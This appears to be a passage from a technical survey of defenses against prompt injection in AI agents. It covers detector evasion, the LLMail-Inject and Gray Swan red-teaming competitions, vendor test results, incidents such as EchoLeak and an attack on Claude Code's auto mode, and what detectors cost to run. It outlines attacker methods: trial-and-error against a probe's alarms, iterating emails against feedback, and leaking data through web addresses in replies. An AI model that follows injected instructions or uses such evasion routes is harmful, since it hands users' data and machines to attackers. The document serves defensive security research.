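Evasion transferred much less to a detector of another kind. The string that halved the layer-24 probe's catch rate only lowered that of ProtectAI's text classifier from 62.5% to 60.0%. If the two detectors' misses were independent, running both would have caught about 79% of the injections under attack (1 − 0.52 × 0.40), with a false alarm rate of up to 10%. However, an attacker who knew about both detectors could try to evade both.

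A text filter might also detect the strings, since those found this way by a program are often gibberish. On early versions of Gemini 1.5, Google's filter for improbable text had a 1% false-alarm rate and caught 69% to 75% of Beam Search attacks, which contain random tokens, but none of the readable attacks.

For a closed model, the attacker would have to practice on a stand-in. Dong and colleagues' Qwen3-8B probe also worked on other models' runs, which suggests that different models represent injections in similarly detectable ways. That similarity could help the attacker, although the models' probes might still miss different injections. None of the experiments described here tested whether text that evades one model's probe also evades another's, so they don't show how much protection a closed model's secrecy gives.

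If a defender can't access the agent's activations and runs the probe on a small open model instead, they lose some of the advantage of secrecy. An attacker who guesses which model they use can download it and train a similar probe. The attacker may not need much data, since a few hundred examples were enough to train a good probe on Qwen3-8B.

A closed product can also reveal a probe's decisions without exposing the model's activations. If the agent stops whenever the probe raises an alarm, an attacker with an account can try injections on their own data and see which ones get through. Seeing only whether the agent stops is less informative than seeing the probe's score, but it is enough for trial and error. Sending flagged text to a second check would make the probe's decisions harder to infer, as long as the product handled text cleared by that check the same way as text the probe never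 flagged.

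## Public competitions with human attackers

Almost all the attacks on internals-based detectors described so far came from programs that researchers ran themselves. LLMail-Inject, a competition that Microsoft and its partners ran from December 2024 to April 2025, let hundreds of outsiders attack such a detector and several black-box defenses. A later competition by the security company Gray Swan AI tested newer models, but without added detectors.

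### An email assistant with five defenses

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated assistant that answered questions about a user's mailbox and could send email. Each contestant played an attacker who could send the user one email. The attack succeeded if the assistant then sent a specific message to the attacker's address and the defense raised no alarm.

In the first two of the four scenarios, the user asked for a summary of the latest two or ten emails, which always included the attacker's. In the other two, the user asked a question, and the model read the attacker's email only if it ranked among the ten most relevant. The fourth also required the assistant to copy a profit forecast from another email.

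The assistant ran on either Phi-3-medium, an open Microsoft model, or GPT-4o-mini, which had instruction-hierarchy training. The defense was spotlighting, Prompt Shields, a model judge, TaskTracker, or all four together. With four scenarios, two models and five defenses, there were 40 challenges. TaskTracker read the hidden states of a Phi model even when the assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini.

Contestants knew which defense they faced but never saw the assistant's reply. After each attempt, they learned whether the email had reached the model, whether a detector had flagged it, and whether the assistant had called the send tool with the right address and contents. They could therefore revise an email until TaskTracker stopped flagging it. Dong and colleagues' automated search for attacks did not revise them against their probes in this way.

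In the main phase, 621 people made 370,724 attempts over eight weeks, and 3,018 attempts (0.8%) succeeded. In about 21,400 other attempts, the assistant made exactly the tool call the attacker wanted, but a detector had flagged the email. The detectors therefore stopped at least 87% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

Emails that evaded detection were less effective. The assistant called the send tool in about 19% of flagged attempts and 4% of unflagged ones. This fits the idea that hiding an injection can weaken it, although some unflagged emails may have been harmless text that contestants sent to test the defenses.

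### How many teams got through

The success rate per attempt counts every failed draft a team wrote before finding a working attack, so Abdelnabi and colleagues preferred to measure the share of teams attempting a challenge who eventually solved it. The first column of figures below gives this share for the fourth scenario with GPT-4o-mini. The second gives the average number of failed attempts before a team's first success, across all scenarios and both models. The last column comes from a later test on 1,000 real Enron emails.

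| Defense | Teams that succeeded | Attempts before first success | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shields | 60.0% | 89 | 0.0% |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% | – | – |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% | 159 | 4.0% |
| Model judge | 31.8% | 506 | 5.0% |
| All four | 16.6% | – | 10.0% |

TaskTracker resisted attacks better than Prompt Shields. Its advantage probably doesn't come from unrelated training data, since its developers had also trained it on the data used for Prompt Shields. But the more secure detectors also raised more false alarms, so part of TaskTracker's lead may come from a stricter threshold. Five of TaskTracker's six developers helped organize the competition, and Prompt Shields is a Microsoft product, so the organizers had a stake in both.

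The full stack was the strongest defense, though it flagged a tenth of the Enron emails. If teams' successes against the four defenses had been independent, about 4% of teams would have beaten all four (0.600 × 0.529 × 0.440 × 0.318). The actual share was four times as high. Skilled teams probably did well against every defense, and two of the leading teams reported that emails able to get past the judge usually got past Prompt Shields and TaskTracker too.

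According to *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)*, a post by Microsoft's security response center, the winning team was one person who solved 36 of the 40 challenges. Eight challenges used the full stack, so this person must have beaten it in at least four of them.

### Which comparisons are fair

The ranking of the three detectors is fairly reliable. In every scenario, successful teams needed the fewest attempts against Prompt Shields and the most against the judge. The ranking also stayed similar when Abdelnabi and colleagues counted only teams that had solved several challenges.

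The exact percentages are much less reliable. They come from the 62 teams that tried at least one challenge in every scenario, and not all of those teams tried every defense, so a handful of teams could account for the gap between TaskTracker and spotlighting. The average numbers of attempts are also uncertain, because a few teams needed thousands.

Comparing scenarios is harder still because teams learned as they went. The first scenario had the shortest input, yet teams attacking GPT-4o-mini succeeded least often in it. Against Prompt Shields, successful teams needed an average of 157 attempts in the first scenario and 49 in the second, probably because they reused what had already worked.

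Every challenge included a defense, so the results don't show how much each defense reduced the number of successful teams. Spotlighting seemed to stop almost every attack on Phi-3 when the input contained ten emails, but the organizers suspect the model couldn't process the marked text properly.

### The second phase and later replays

A second phase in spring 2025 used only the first two scenarios. Out of 90,916 attempts, 306 (0.3%) succeeded, and none beat the full stack on GPT-4o-mini. The organizers had blocked known attacks and their paraphrases, updated all three detectors, removed special tokens from the input, and replaced spotlighting with simpler delimiters and instructions. They made these changes together, so the results don't show which ones helped.

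Afterward, Abdelnabi and colleagues ran every detector on all the emails that had made the assistant call the send tool. They chose settings at which none of the detectors flagged any of their synthetic harmless emails. The table gives the share of attacks caught:

| Detector | Main phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shields, original | 60.4% | 42.5% |
| Prompt Shields, updated | 67.8% | 48.7% |
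| TaskTracker on Phi-3 | 76.1% | 89.6% |
| TaskTracker on Phi-3.5 MoE | 94.9% | 99.1% |
| TaskTracker on Phi-4 | 88.1% | 99.8% |
| Model judge | 99.4% | 96.5% |

Contestants in the second phase had to find new wordings. Prompt Shields caught fewer of those attacks and TaskTracker caught more, which suggests that TaskTracker generalized better. The comparison still isn't quite equal, because Prompt Shields flagged none of the Enron emails even at its competition threshold and might have caught more attacks with a lower one.

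High catch rates didn't make the detectors secure against persistent attackers. The judge caught 99.4% of attacks from the main phase, missing about 150 emails, but nearly a third of teams beat it in the challenge with GPT-4o-mini described above.

The assistants ran on models from 2024, so the success rates are a poor guide to current agents. However, the attacks worked better than might be expected on later models, which are now old too. Without further changes, they succeeded 47% of the time on GPT-5 mini, 32% on Meta-SecAlign 70B and 23% on GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. By comparison, attacks on GPT-5 succeeded at most 0.2% of the time on agent benchmarks with fixed attack templates.

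### The Gray Swan competition

Gray Swan ran a competition with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several AI developers that compared how well models resist injections without added defenses. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. An earlier competition, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025), drew 1.8 million attempts.

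The organizers asked vendors to switch off any filters that normally run alongside their models. The results therefore measure the resistance the models acquired in training, so the competition tested only black-box defenses. Dziemian and colleagues leave open whether activation probes could have caught the attacks.

The 41 scenarios covered agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. Participants saw the whole conversation up to the injection and knew which action they had to cause, which is more than real attackers usually know.

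Participants successfully attacked every model. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Excluding four pilot scenarios, participants succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Claude and GPT models generally did best, and open-weight models, including Meta-SecAlign, tended to do worse. General capability was only weakly related to robustness.

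These rates understate how often agents were hijacked, because in most scenarios an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final reply also showed no sign of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply met the requirements in about 53% of those cases, which gives its published rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5's reply met the requirements in only 23.7% of the cases where it took the harmful action, so it must have taken that action in roughly 2% of attempts, four times its published rate.

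Participants chose which models to attack, but the organizers hid the models' names, and most models had 130 to 160 attackers each. Attack success rates weren't higher for models with more attackers. Most models ran without extended thinking, though, which may have made some of them easier to hijack.

### Attacks that work on other models

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5 and succeeded 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25% to 64% of the time on the more vulnerable models.

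Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack can get past strong safety training only if it exploits a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions. Participants may also have targeted Claude Opus 4.5 with attacks that had already worked elsewhere, which would make transfer look stronger than it is. Either way, a developer who tests a robust model only with attacks collected from weaker ones will probably overestimate its security.

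This problem affects the 95 attacks on Qwen that Gray Swan made public. To limit misuse, it chose attacks that had failed on every closed model in the competition, so those models would get nearly perfect scores on that set.

### What people find that programs miss

Human attackers can produce more varied attacks than automated ones. *Gandalf the Red* (2025), which collects attacks through a public password-guessing game, notes that automated attackers struggle to produce diverse attacks. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large collection of attacks may be mostly repetition.

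Thousands of successful attacks in a competition may represent far fewer ideas. In Gray Swan's competition, the 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity. One person produced the largest group of near-identical attacks, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

Many of the attacks in LLMail-Inject read like ordinary work email. Contestants found these attacks without seeing the assistant's replies or any detector's score, feedback that many automated methods rely on. But contestants also used automation. One leading team had a language model write variants of a successful email, and about one in every 10 to 15 variants worked.

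Automated attackers may now be better than people at finding attacks on the newest models. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that OpenAI's GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. That comparison depends on how much time and how many attempts the people had. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) reports that attacks from Gray Swan's competition now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models, while automated search still finds injections that work. The figure of less than 1% comes from replaying old attacks, so it doesn't show that people could no longer find new ones.

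### Prizes, time limits and feedback

Competition rules affect where people spend their effort. LLMail-Inject offered $10,000 in its main phase and gave more points for challenges that few teams had solved. Excluding the speed bonus, a challenge solved by three teams was worth about 16 times as much as one solved by 20. This encouraged strong teams to work on the full stack of defenses. Failed attempts carried no penalty, which lowered the success rate per attempt but helped teams eventually succeed.

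The results also depend on how long a competition runs. Gray Swan's participants competed for $40,000 in prizes over three weeks, and on every model the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. With more time, they would probably have found more attacks, even on Claude Opus 4.5. Similarly, nobody beat LLMail-Inject's improved stack on GPT-4o-mini in five weeks, but that doesn't show it was unbreakable.

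More feedback would probably have raised the success rates in LLMail-Inject. The winner told MSRC that they would have liked to read the assistant's replies, since a real attacker would test attacks on their own account first. Gray Swan's participants could read the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging.

Gray Swan has since repeated its competition several times. Its latest challenge, announced in October 2026, offered $300,000 (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the targets as production agent harnesses, the software that runs a model as an agent in real products, which could make the results more relevant to deployed agents. But Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that fewer people now have both the skill and the willingness to attack frontier models. A lower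 success rate may therefore partly reflect a shortage of good attackers.

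## Measurements and incidents from deployed products

AI companies can test defenses running in real products, but they also choose the tests and which results to publish. Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures. Its *system cards*, the safety reports it releases with new models, give attack success rates with and without some of its safeguards.

### Do Anthropic's probes read activations?

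Anthropic runs what it calls prompt injection probes in many of its products. According to the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, these check tool outputs for text resembling an injected command before the model can act on it. Researchers usually use "probe" for a classifier that reads hidden states, but Anthropic doesn't say whether its probes do, either in that card or in the September card for Claude Fable 5.1. In an earlier post about its browser extension, Anthropic described "classifiers" that scan all untrusted content, which could just as well be text filters.

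The results below therefore show how much a detector on tool outputs can help in a product, but they aren't evidence for internals-based detectors in particular.

### Coding and computer use

The coding and computer-use tests in the July card use Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human testers. Shade made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 computer-use scenarios, in which the agent operated a graphical interface. "Thinking" means the model reasons at length before it acts. Mythos 5 is a more capable model with restricted access.

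| Setting and model | No probes: attempts that succeeded | No probes: scenarios broken | With probes: attempts | With probes: scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Opus 4.8 without thinking | 17.44% | 38 of 40 | 4.11% | 26 of 40 |
| Coding, Opus 4.8 with thinking | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Coding, Opus 5 with thinking | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Coding, Mythos 5 with thinking | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 0.41% | 11 of 40 |
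| Computer use, Opus 4.8 with thinking | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 5.11% | 8 of 14 |
| Computer use, Opus 5 with thinking | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |

Probes helped much more in coding than in computer use. On Opus 4.8 with thinking, they cut successful attempts by 70% in coding but only 28% in computer use. In computer use, the attacker also broke one more scenario with the probes on than with them off. That difference is probably chance, since a model's responses vary between runs, but it shows that a modest cut in the success rate per attempt may matter little to an attacker who gets 200 tries. The earlier Opus 4.6 had a similar problem. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts broke 78.6% of computer-use scenarios without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

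Upgrading the model seems to have helped more than adding probes. Without probes, there were 92% fewer successful attempts against Opus 5 than against Opus 4.8 in both settings. However, the coding comparison favors the newer model, because Gray Swan trained the attacker on earlier models and then ran it on Opus 5. Some of its attacks may have exploited weaknesses that Opus 5 does not share.

The probes may also have been tested under easy conditions. Anthropic doesn't describe any attacker who tried to evade them, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the probes would work against one who did.

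### A stronger attacker

In the card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic corrects some of its earlier results because Gray Swan found that runs labeled "without thinking" on the Claude 5 models had thinking turned on. For Opus 5 in computer use, the corrected attack success rate without thinking or probes is 3.57%, compared with 0.39% in the July card. With thinking, it is 0.18%.

The September card also introduces a stronger version of the coding attacker, which Gray Swan trained for longer and on more varied attacks. This version trained on the same 40 scenarios used in the test. Anthropic calls this a stress test that gives the attacker more help than Anthropic would expect in the real world.

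| Model | No probes: attempts that succeeded | No probes: scenarios broken | With probes: attempts | With probes: scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 with thinking | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Fable 5 with thinking | 86.87% | 40 of 40 | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
| Opus 5 with thinking | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 with thinking | 19.47% | 36 of 40 | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |
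| Sonnet 5 without thinking | 40.30% | 40 of 40 | 37.51% | 40 of 40 |

On Opus 5, the probes cut successful attempts by 80%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario. The probes would seriously hinder an attacker who can send only one message, but would barely hinder one who can try 200 times.

On Sonnet 5 without thinking, the probes removed only 7% of successful attempts, and 37.51% of all attempts still succeeded. On Opus 5, the probes must have stopped at least 73% of all attempts, because the success rate fell by that much. These results don't fit a single text filter that screened the same attacks for both models and blocked everything it flagged, since such a filter would have let no more than about 27% of attempts on Sonnet 5 succeed.

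At least one of those assumptions must be wrong. Anthropic may use different probes for different models, as it would probably have to if the probes read activations. The attacker may also have sent different text to each model. Or a flag may only warn the model, so the outcome depends on how the model responds. Anthropic described something similar for its browser extension, where classifiers "adjust Claude's behavior" when they identify an attack. The Sonnet 5 result is therefore compatible with probes that read activations, but it doesn't establish that they do.

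### A safeguard that hands the task to an older model

Anthropic's newest models have separate classifiers that screen for dangerous requests about hacking or biology. When the hacking classifier flags a request, the product can pass it to Opus 4.8, which answers in place of the newer model. The September tests were the first to include this *fallback*.

In a repeat of the coding test with the original attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. The attacks succeeded 9.77% of the time when Opus 4.8 answered, and in none of the 369 cases Fable 5.1 answered. A safeguard against misuse by users had made the product easier for outsiders to hijack. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

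The fallback also affects comparisons between the two cards. The same attacker had a success rate of 0.56% against Opus 5 in July and 2.68% in September, but in September Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5.

With the stronger attacker, the classifier sent about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests to Opus 4.8. Every successful attack was on one of those requests rather than the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This is encouraging, but the classifier sent away the requests that looked most like hacking, which may have included the most effective injections.

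Opus 5 did much worse. Anthropic confirms that some of the successful attacks were on Opus 5 itself. If Opus 4.8 again answered 57% of the requests, at least 79% of the attacks on Opus 5 itself must have worked to reach the total of 90.93%, even if every attack on Opus 4.8 worked. This is a rough estimate, because Anthropic doesn't give the fallback share for that test. Still, it suggests that much of the apparent improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 depended on a weak attacker.

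### Browser use and auto mode

Anthropic's browser tests don't isolate the effect of the probes. They compare a model without safeguards to the same model in *auto mode*, which combines the probes with a second classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls. The July card covers 129 simulated web environments, with ten attempts at each. All the figures here are for models with thinking on:

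| Model | No safeguards: attempts that succeeded | No safeguards: scenarios broken | Auto mode: attempts | Auto mode: scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

The action classifier probably accounts for much of the reduction. If the probes had removed 70% of successful attempts on Opus 4.8, as they did in coding, the success rate would still have been about 9%. But Anthropic gives no results for either layer alone. Anthropic also intends the two layers to fail independently, and the test doesn't show that they do.

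An older browser test does measure the input side separately from the model. When it released Opus 4.5 in late 2025, Anthropic compared the original safeguards in its Chrome extension with improved ones, using an attacker that tried and combined known techniques up to 100 times per environment:

| Model | No safeguards | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
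| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The original safeguards reduced successful attacks by 5% to 22%, and the improved ones reduced them by 80% to 86%. Improving the safeguards helped every model more than switching from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 did. Anthropic improved both the classifiers and the way the product responds to an alarm, so better detection may explain only part of the gain.

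The zeros for auto mode, which drew headlines such as The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, are good results but don't prove immunity. With no failures in 129 scenarios, the true failure rate on similar scenarios could still be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. According to the September card, which repeats the test with 110 environments, Anthropic developed the attacks against Opus 4.7 and then applied them to newer models. Nobody revised them to get past auto mode, so the test was static in this respect.

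### The attack on Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic made auto mode the default in most plans for its coding agent, Claude Code, on August 14, 2026. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's Cat Wu as saying "we've pretty much mitigated every attack." Less than two weeks later, Rehberger published an attack that worked on Opus 5 in auto mode.

In one attack, asking Claude Code to summarize a web page was enough to let the attacker's code run on the user's computer. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, the agent refused to run a program the attacker supplied, but this refusal led it to handle the attacker's files in another way. Willison (2026) explains that the agent then ran ordinary-looking code without noticing that this would also execute one of those files.

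Every layer failed. The model followed the page's instructions and took on a task the user hadn't requested. The probes either didn't flag the page or didn't change what the agent did next. As Crosley points out in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the action classifier approved a series of steps that each looked reasonable. In a few runs, the classifier also blocked the agent's attempts to stop the harmful code.

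The attack worked in three of five runs. One version of a second attack also worked in three of five runs, and another worked in four of five. Rehberger warns that these samples are too small to establish a general success rate. With three successes in five runs, the true rate could be from about 15% to 95%.

An outside company commissioned by Anthropic tested Opus 5 in auto mode on 72 scenarios, ten times each, and no attack succeeded. This shows that auto mode very reliably stops the attacks in those scenarios. It doesn't contradict Rehberger's result, because he was looking for an attack that auto mode would miss, and he found one. Anthropic told him that auto mode was working as designed, which suggests that users shouldn't treat it as a guarantee. Someone who needs a guarantee should also limit what the agent's computer can reach, so that a hijack does less damage.

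### Later models and pasted text

In its September 2026 card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every prompt injection test. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a similar improvement in the smaller Haiku 5.5.

But Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in text that users paste into the conversation, according to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026). Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, also lists pasted text among the differences from Opus 5.

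One would expect this weakness in a defense that relies on role tags, because the software puts pasted text under the user's tag. Training a model to distrust tool outputs doesn't help here. The probes may not help either, because Anthropic describes them as inspecting tool results. A user who wants help with a suspicious email would be safer letting the agent open it through the mail tool than pasting it in.

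### The Gray Swan benchmark

The only figures that compare several companies' current models on the same attacks come from a benchmark built from Gray Swan's competitions. The July version has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and the September version has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within one attempt or within 15:

| Model | July, 1 attempt | July, 15 attempts | September, 1 attempt | September, 15 attempts |
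|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | – | 0.6% | 6.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | – | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | – | – |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | – | – | 9.2% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most robust model from outside Anthropic in September. Attacks on most of the others had a success rate between 24% and 53% within 15 attempts. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without probes and the other companies' models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards, so this difference in setup probably doesn't favor Claude.

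The benchmark may also favor Claude because it replays a fixed set of attacks, which people wrote against models other than those in Anthropic's card. The card leaves out models that participants had attacked in recent competitions, because those models tend to do worse. Gray Swan selected attacks that had worked on several models, which makes them harder to resist, but replayed attacks can still make a robust model look safer than it is. For example, the benchmark's attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in at most 4.8% of cases within 15 attempts, while more than 90% of single attempts by the stronger version of Shade succeeded, though in different scenarios and partly because of the fallback.

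The score for Opus 5 also more than doubled between July and September, although the model was the same. The new scenarios and attacks are a more likely explanation than the fallback, which Anthropic found made little difference to the Fable models on this benchmark.

### What OpenAI, Google and Microsoft publish

OpenAI's models rank in opposite orders on the company's own tests and on Gray Swan's. TechRepublic reports that in OpenAI's tests, indirect injections succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, so Luna looks slightly more robust than the other two. On Gray Swan's July benchmark, the success rates within 15 attempts were 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. The differences in OpenAI's results are small, and the two tests used different attacks. Still, when the ranking of one company's models differs this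 much between tests, a single average from that company is a poor basis for comparing its models with another company's.

OpenAI's figures also don't show how much each layer of defense contributes. In its coverage of the Opus 4.8 card, VentureBeat notes that Anthropic breaks down its results by the kind of environment the agent works in, while other developers don't. The breakdown matters because Opus 4.8 had an attack success rate of about 7% in coding but 31.5% in the browser.

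Google's 2025 study, described earlier, tested older models in simulated settings, so it doesn't show how well the combined defenses in a current Google product work.

The layers of defense Microsoft has described include hardened system prompts, spotlighting, Prompt Shields and FIDES, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Unlike the rest, FIDES tracks which data came from untrusted sources and uses fixed rules outside the model to limit what an agent may do with that data, so it doesn't depend on recognizing an attack. PYMNTS gives no success rates for any of these layers. The closest public evidence is the LLMail-Inject competition, which tested an older version of Prompt Shields on a simulated assistant.

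### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that Aim Security discovered and Microsoft fixed in 2025, got past Microsoft's layered defenses. Reddy and Gujral (2025) analyze it in *EchoLeak*. The attacker only had to send the victim an email, and the victim didn't have to open it or click on anything. When the victim later asked Copilot an ordinary question about work, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents, follow the email's instructions, and put confidential information into a web address in its reply. The victim's browser then loaded that address automatically, which sent the information out.

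The attack got past three layers of defense. Microsoft's injection classifier, an input filter, didn't flag the email. A second filter was supposed to remove outside links from Copilot's replies, but it missed links written in certain ways. The last layer restricted which websites the page could contact, but one of the approved Microsoft services could pass a request on to the attacker's server.

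The first failure could be expected from earlier tests of text filters, since the attacker could choose the wording freely. The other two involved ordinary software rules, which Microsoft could fix much more definitively than it could fix a classifier. A classifier on outgoing tool calls, like the one in auto mode, might not have helped, because the information left through the displayed reply without needing a tool call.

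## What each defense costs to run

A detector has to check every tool output an agent reads, and nearly all are harmless. Its running cost therefore depends mainly on how long it takes to check harmless text and how often it raises a false alarm.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose an agent handles one million tool outputs, and 1% of them contain an injection. A detector with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate catches 9,500 of the 10,000 injections. It also flags 9,900 of the 990,000 harmless outputs, so 49% of its 19,400 alarms are real.

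If only one output in 10,000 contains an injection, the same detector catches 95 of the 100 injections and flags 9,999 harmless outputs. Fewer than 1% of its alarms are now real. For a detection rate *d*, a false-alarm rate *f* and a share of attacks *a*:

share of alarms that are real = d·a / (d·a + f·(1 − a))

If one output in 10,000 is an attack, a defense needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.01% for half its alarms to be real. Most tests are too small to measure a rate that low. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, the text filter Horizon-Labs flagged none of AgentDojo's 339 clean outputs, but its false-alarm rate on similar outputs could still be as high as 0.9%, at 95% confidence.

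If the agent stops at every alarm, the share of tasks stopped is higher than the share of outputs flagged, because one task involves several outputs. AgentDojo's tasks average 3.5 outputs each. ProtectAI's first filter flagged 3.5% of the outputs, which was enough to stop 12.4% of the tasks. If alarms were independent, a false-alarm rate of 1% per output would stop about 40% of tasks that involve 50 outputs.

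The 15 filters in that study flagged between 0% and 79% of AgentDojo's clean outputs and would have stopped between 0% and 98% of the tasks. Some of the flagged text was ordinary. When one user asked the agent to update a password and pay a bill, PIGuard gave its maximum score of 1.00 to the bank's confirmation that the password had changed. On τ-bench, the two general-purpose models acting as judges flagged 4.4% and 5.4% of clean outputs, enough to stop 9.0% and 9.6% of the tasks, while Prompt Guard 2 flagged none.

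### Sending alarms to a second check

A second check lets the agent continue after a false alarm, but running it on each alarm takes time and computation. Kale and Vishwanath projected this overhead for one million tool outputs, assuming 1% were attacks. They say 1% is close to an estimate for résumés but higher than estimates for web pages.

The table gives medians for six models in familiar applications. The standard probe raises many false alarms because it responds partly to an output's position and formatting.

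| Threshold | Standard probe: second checks | Successful attacks caught | Probe with matched negatives: second checks | Successful attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default (0.5) | 315,000 | 100% | 74,000 | 99% |
| Carried over from the training applications | 20,000 | 79% | 21,000 | 95% |
| Set on local traffic | 18,000 | 86% | 31,000 | 94% |

If each alarm takes one second to check, checking all of them at the default threshold takes about 88 hours with the standard probe and 21 hours with the retrained one. Only 10,000 of the outputs are attacks, so at least 97% of the standard probe's alarms and at least 86% of the retrained probe's are false.

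A stricter threshold saves more checks than retraining does. With the carried-over threshold, the two probes need about the same number of checks, but the retrained one catches more attacks. Most of that improvement comes from the new classifier, which catches 91% of attacks even with the standard training data, but needs 45,000 checks when trained that way.

Retraining the probe matters more if the agent reads many harmless instructions, such as requests between colleagues. If half of all normal outputs contained one, the default threshold would require 611,000 checks with the standard probe and 191,000 with the retrained one. The carried-over threshold would require 82,000 and 73,000 respectively, a much smaller difference.

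An operator can spread the checking over many machines, but the user still has to wait. For a task with ten tool outputs, the default threshold would add an average of about 3.2 seconds with the standard probe and 0.7 seconds with the retrained one. The projection also assumes the second check recognizes every attack it receives, and no judge tested against adaptive attackers has done that.

### How long text filters and judges take

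The smallest text filters add almost no delay. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes one that turns short stretches of text into vectors and applies a linear classifier. It checked emails of 100 to 500 words in an average of 0.9 to 2.9 milliseconds on a laptop without a GPU. Larger filters usually take tens of milliseconds. In *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026), three layers of checks on inputs, retrieved documents and replies added a median of 61 milliseconds on a data-center GPU.

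A model judge takes much longer than a light detector. *Send a SCOUT First* (2026) measured 1.46 seconds for the judge and 0.06 seconds for the detector. In *CAITLYN* (2026), a judge took 3.72 seconds per AgentDojo case and cost $0.00068. At that price, judging a million outputs would cost $680, and judging only the retrained probe's 74,000 alarms would cost about $50. So an operator is likely to mind the delay more than the price, although a judge that reads long conversations would cost more.

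The extra time can improve detection. On AgentDojo, CAITLYN's judge caught all the attacks and a small detector caught 96%. On three other sets of attacks, the judge caught 50% to 76% and the small detector caught 15% to 45%.

A slower judge isn't necessarily much better. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) compared judges by F1, a score that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite scored 0.844 in 1.5 seconds, GPT-5.1 scored 0.871 in about 4 seconds, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.863 in 5.9 seconds. These are older models, so current judges may be faster.

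The fine-tuned small language model in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) writes an explanation of about 36 words before its verdict, which causes part of its delay. It took a median of 404 milliseconds per request, or 293 with faster serving software. Processing 32 requests together reduced the average to 37 milliseconds per request, but each batch takes about 1.2 seconds, and an agent may have to wait for the whole batch.

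An operator can also save time by using the judge only for difficult cases. SCOUT predicts which cases the lightweight detector can handle, and it sent the other 256 of 450 to the judge. This saved an average of 0.60 seconds per request, while the prediction took 0.025 seconds.

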